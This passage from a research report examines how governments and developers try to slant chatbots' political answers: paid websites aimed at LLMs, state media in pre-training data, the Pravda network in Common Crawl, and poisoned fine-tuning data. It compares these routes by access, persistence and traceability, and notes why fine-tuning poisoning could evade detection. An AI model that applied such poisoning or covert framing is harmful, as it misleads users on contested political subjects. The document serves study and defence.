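Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an attacker has planted a slanted narrative this way. If they think such an attack would have a 90% chance of being publicly reported, the lack of reported cases should lower their estimate to about 9%. If they think the chance of a report is only 10%, their estimate should fall only to about 47%. The experiments on filters and audits suggest that the chance of a report is low, since most checks missed a slant that nobody had described in advance. Companies also rarely publish their fine-tuning data, and one that found a poisoned set might prefer to retrain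 its model quietly. But the lack of cases isn't evidence of skilled attackers, because we would also see no cases if nobody had tried.

### Governments that pay for content aimed at chatbots

People do try to change how chatbots present political subjects, sometimes under contract. In August 2025, the Israeli government hired a consultancy run by Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump. The Quincy Institute's *Israel is paying millions to train AI chatbots* (2026) quotes the agreement as promising "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* counts at least 11 resulting sites, including a legal blog, a fact-checking site and a page critical of Iran. They look independent, but each carries a statement that the consultancy runs it on behalf of the State of Israel.

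Parscale confirmed the aim to the newspaper. He said the sites correct false claims by Iran and that he had disclosed everything the law requires. His defence of the sites' accuracy does not address the framing that the contract pays for.

It is hard to tell how much of the money goes towards chatbots. A June filing with the US Department of Justice by Clock Tower X (2026), Parscale's consultancy, lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, or $31.5 million in total. It describes them only as digital advertising for a nationwide campaign against antisemitism, and does not mention chatbots. The original contract also covered search engine optimisation and conventional media, with a target of 50 million views a month.

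Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that, to prepare the material, a company in which Parscale's firm invests simulated what AI platforms would be most likely to pick up. The company then built an imitation platform and tested whether it drew on the sites.

Reports conflict on whether the campaign worked. Parscale's team told Axios that it was having success but gave no data. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites. *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report that draws on other outlets, mentions tests in which Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini did cite the sites. Chatbots' search results vary with the question and the day, so a few queries can show that a citation is possible but not how common it is.

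A second Israeli-funded project, the Hanover Institute, looks more like a research organisation. It published 124 reports on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism in nine days, according to Wullman (2026). Antipov notes that nearly every title is a question someone might ask a chatbot, and the site originally included a file meant for language models to read. An analyst at NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports contain the statistics and citations that language models tend to draw on.

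The American firm Piro created the institute. Responsible Statecraft reports that Piro received $900,000 from Israel for its work, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the work order for that sum is for a digital storytelling pilot. Its largest item is $400,000 for video production, and it does not mention chatbots. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* connects more than a dozen of the institute's articles to a separate $100,000 campaign. The documents for that campaign also do not list influencing language models as a goal. Politico inferred the goal from the articles' format, and in its tests ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the institute when asked neutral questions. After the first press reports, the institute added a statement that its sponsor does not choose topics or approve conclusions.

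Antipov distinguishes this approach from classic data poisoning because these publishers only put pages on the open web, hoping that chatbots will find them now and that developers will include them in training data later.

### How often chatbots repeat state narratives

Two studies from late 2026 measured how chatbots handle Russian state narratives, with very different headline figures. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with web search. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%.

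Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, summarise a much larger study they published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December. Their system automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news reports on Ukraine, put them to five models, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about narratives the Kremlin was promoting aligned with those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

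Greene and Shapiro think earlier studies found higher rates mainly because they were too small, but size alone cannot explain the gap with GDI's results. With 128 independent answers, a measured rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so chance would not produce that result if the true rate were 10%. The margin is wider if many answers were to the same question, but not wide enough to explain the gap. The choice of questions matters more, as Greene and Shapiro also suggest when they criticise "opaquely selected questions".

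GDI deliberately asked about data voids, which are topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. According to GDI, it had not, so no mainstream outlet had reported that it had. A chatbot that searched for the answer found mostly Russian state media. The rate that a study measures therefore depends on v, the share of its questions that fall into such voids:

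overall rate = v · (rate in voids) + (1 − v) · (rate elsewhere)

Suppose a model repeats false claims in 70% of its answers about data voids and in 4% of its other answers. A test made up only of questions about voids would give a rate of 70%, while a test in which 5% of the questions concern voids would give 7.3%. The two studies' results could therefore describe the same chatbot, but an exact comparison isn't possible because neither study reports what share of its questions concerned voids.

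The studies also count different things. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeat a claim and then warn the reader about it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all 128 answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, whereas in the larger study it almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective. The studies may have used different versions of Claude, but a model would plausibly correct claims less often when it can't find information to correct them with.

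For someone who asks an ordinary question about the war, Greene and Shapiro's figure is the better guide. GDI's figure shows how bad the results can be when a claim has no competing coverage online, but nobody has established how often people ask about such claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) fits the more reassuring figure. The chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard wrote about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, though some of the AI summaries above search results called for more caution.

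GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. The block reduced the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 of 34), but the sample was too small to show a difference. A claim may also have reached the model through unblocked pages.

These studies measured whether chatbots repeated particular claims or arguments, such as the claim about Volnoye, which a reader can check against a map. They provide much less evidence about answers that are accurate but leave out many of the relevant facts.

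### State media in pre-training data

Text in a model's training data can affect its answers even when the model does not search the web. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this route for Chinese state media in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They began with about 730,000 articles that the government had scripted or distributed through an official study app. They searched for long shared passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from web pages.

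About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. A modest share of a dataset can thus be a large share of its text about one subject, as with poisoned fine-tuning examples. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching text in place.

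Commercial developers do not disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested the developers' models for memorised text. They gave each model the first ten words of a 20-word phrase typical of state media and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued pre-training Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web pages. The original model's answer to whether China is an autocracy was yes. After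 training on non-scripted news, the answer was that China is a hybrid, and after training on scripted news it was no, with a reference to a "people's democracy".

Of the real-world evidence, this result is closest to the poisoning experiments, because actual propaganda shifted the framing of a political subject. But every document in the added set was state-scripted, and Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so it had little clean text to offset the propaganda. A few dozen such articles among thousands of others might have a much smaller effect.

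The evidence for commercial models is indirect. GPT-3.5 answered political questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English, and the difference also appeared with questions from real users. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, models portrayed the government more favourably in the local language when the state had more control over the media. Other differences between languages could contribute to both results. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state media in the training data best explains the results together. They also believe that the influence so far has been largely unintentional, because the Chinese government wrote its articles for Chinese readers.

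The Pravda network seems to target language models. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects this to "almost certainly skew future LLM responses". That prediction goes beyond its evidence, because each monthly release of the archive contains about 2 billion items, developers filter them before training, and nearly all of the Pravda articles are too recent to have been in the training data of the model that DFRLab tested.

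That model was the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. DFRLab gave it the opening of a 2023 article in which the Russian broadcaster RT made a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. The archive had captured that article at least 17 times. It had also captured nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, but the model reproduced none of the text that DFRLab tested. The archive saved pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, without their text because the archive's crawler does not run the scripts that load it.

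DFRLab concludes that success often depends on luck. The test has two limitations. A model can learn from a text without memorising it, so the Doppelgänger pages may have been in the training data after all. Also, a model that can recite an RT article from its first sentence will not necessarily take RT's side when a user asks about Ukraine.

Clock Tower X's sites are in the same archive, and Antipov reports 912 captures of their pages between January and June 2026. DFRLab warns that 250 documents were enough to poison a model in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But those documents made the model produce gibberish after a rare trigger, whereas articles about Israel have to compete with everything else written about Israel.

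### Slants that developers choose themselves

A model's developer has the easiest access to it. Waight and colleagues mention DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model whose answers closely matched the Chinese government's political preferences. They also note that xAI acknowledged that a change to the response software of its chatbot, Grok, had steered it towards a particular political topic. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI blamed a software update rather than the underlying model, and reversed the update.

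Users noticed Grok's behaviour quickly because it was crude and appeared in public. A developer who wanted a gentler slant could instruct the model to stress one side, as researchers did in the experiments on readers, or fine-tune it on slanted answers. Such fine-tuning would not count as poisoning, since the developer intends the result, but an outsider might be unable to tell it from poisoning. The source of DeepSeek's lean is similarly unclear. People publicly blamed Chinese regulation of the company, but Waight and colleagues' results suggest that Chinese web text could account for some of it.

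### The routes compared

| Route | Access needed | How long the effect lasts | How an investigator could trace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages that chatbots find by searching | A website | Until the search tool drops the page or better coverage appears | Citations usually name the page |
| Web pages that enter pre-training data | A website that crawlers can read and filters let through | In the weights, and again in later models if the text stays online | Partly, through public archives and tests for memorised text |
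| State control of a country's media | Power over many publishers | As above, and renewed daily | Partly, by matching passages and comparing languages |
| Instructions from the developer or operator | Control of the product | Until someone changes the instruction | Easy for the company, hard for outsiders unless it publishes the instruction |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Control of training | In the weights | Company records |
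| Poisoned fine-tuning data | A place among the people who write, sell or rate examples | In the weights, and possibly in student models | Only with the training data and records of who supplied each example |

Even the first row has exceptions. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing its sources, so GDI's researchers had to infer them from the wording of the answers.

Later clean training nearly erased one planted behaviour in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. DFRLab's claim that a full retrain is the only remedy once harmful text is in the weights is therefore too strong as a general rule. However, a company would have to know that something had been planted before it could try to remove it.

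### Motive and opportunity for a fine-tuning attack

The Israeli contract shows that at least one government has paid to change how chatbots frame a subject, and the Pravda network suggests that Russia wants something similar and is willing to use covert sites to get it. Neither establishes a motive to poison fine-tuning data. Parscale's firm and Piro registered with the US government and published their contracts. A client who will pay for disclosed websites may not want to pay someone to deceive a data vendor, and websites are cheap enough that many clients will never look for another method.

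The weaknesses of the web route could push a determined actor toward poisoning fine-tuning data instead. False claims planted on the web spread best through chatbots when other coverage is missing, so they don't help someone who wants to change the framing of a famous conflict. Search tools can also block the sites, and journalists can follow citations back to whoever paid for them. Poisoned fine-tuning data would avoid those last two problems, and the laboratory results suggest that it might work on some well-covered subjects. It is unknown whether anyone has reasoned this way.

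The real cases add little to what the experiments and the data trade already show about opportunity. None involves a person who slipped political examples into a vendor's work. The most relevant finding may be that 88% of the documents sharing passages with Chinese state media come from sites not known to be government or news outlets. A contractor who gathers material from the web could therefore put a government's framing into a fine-tuning set without knowing where it came from.
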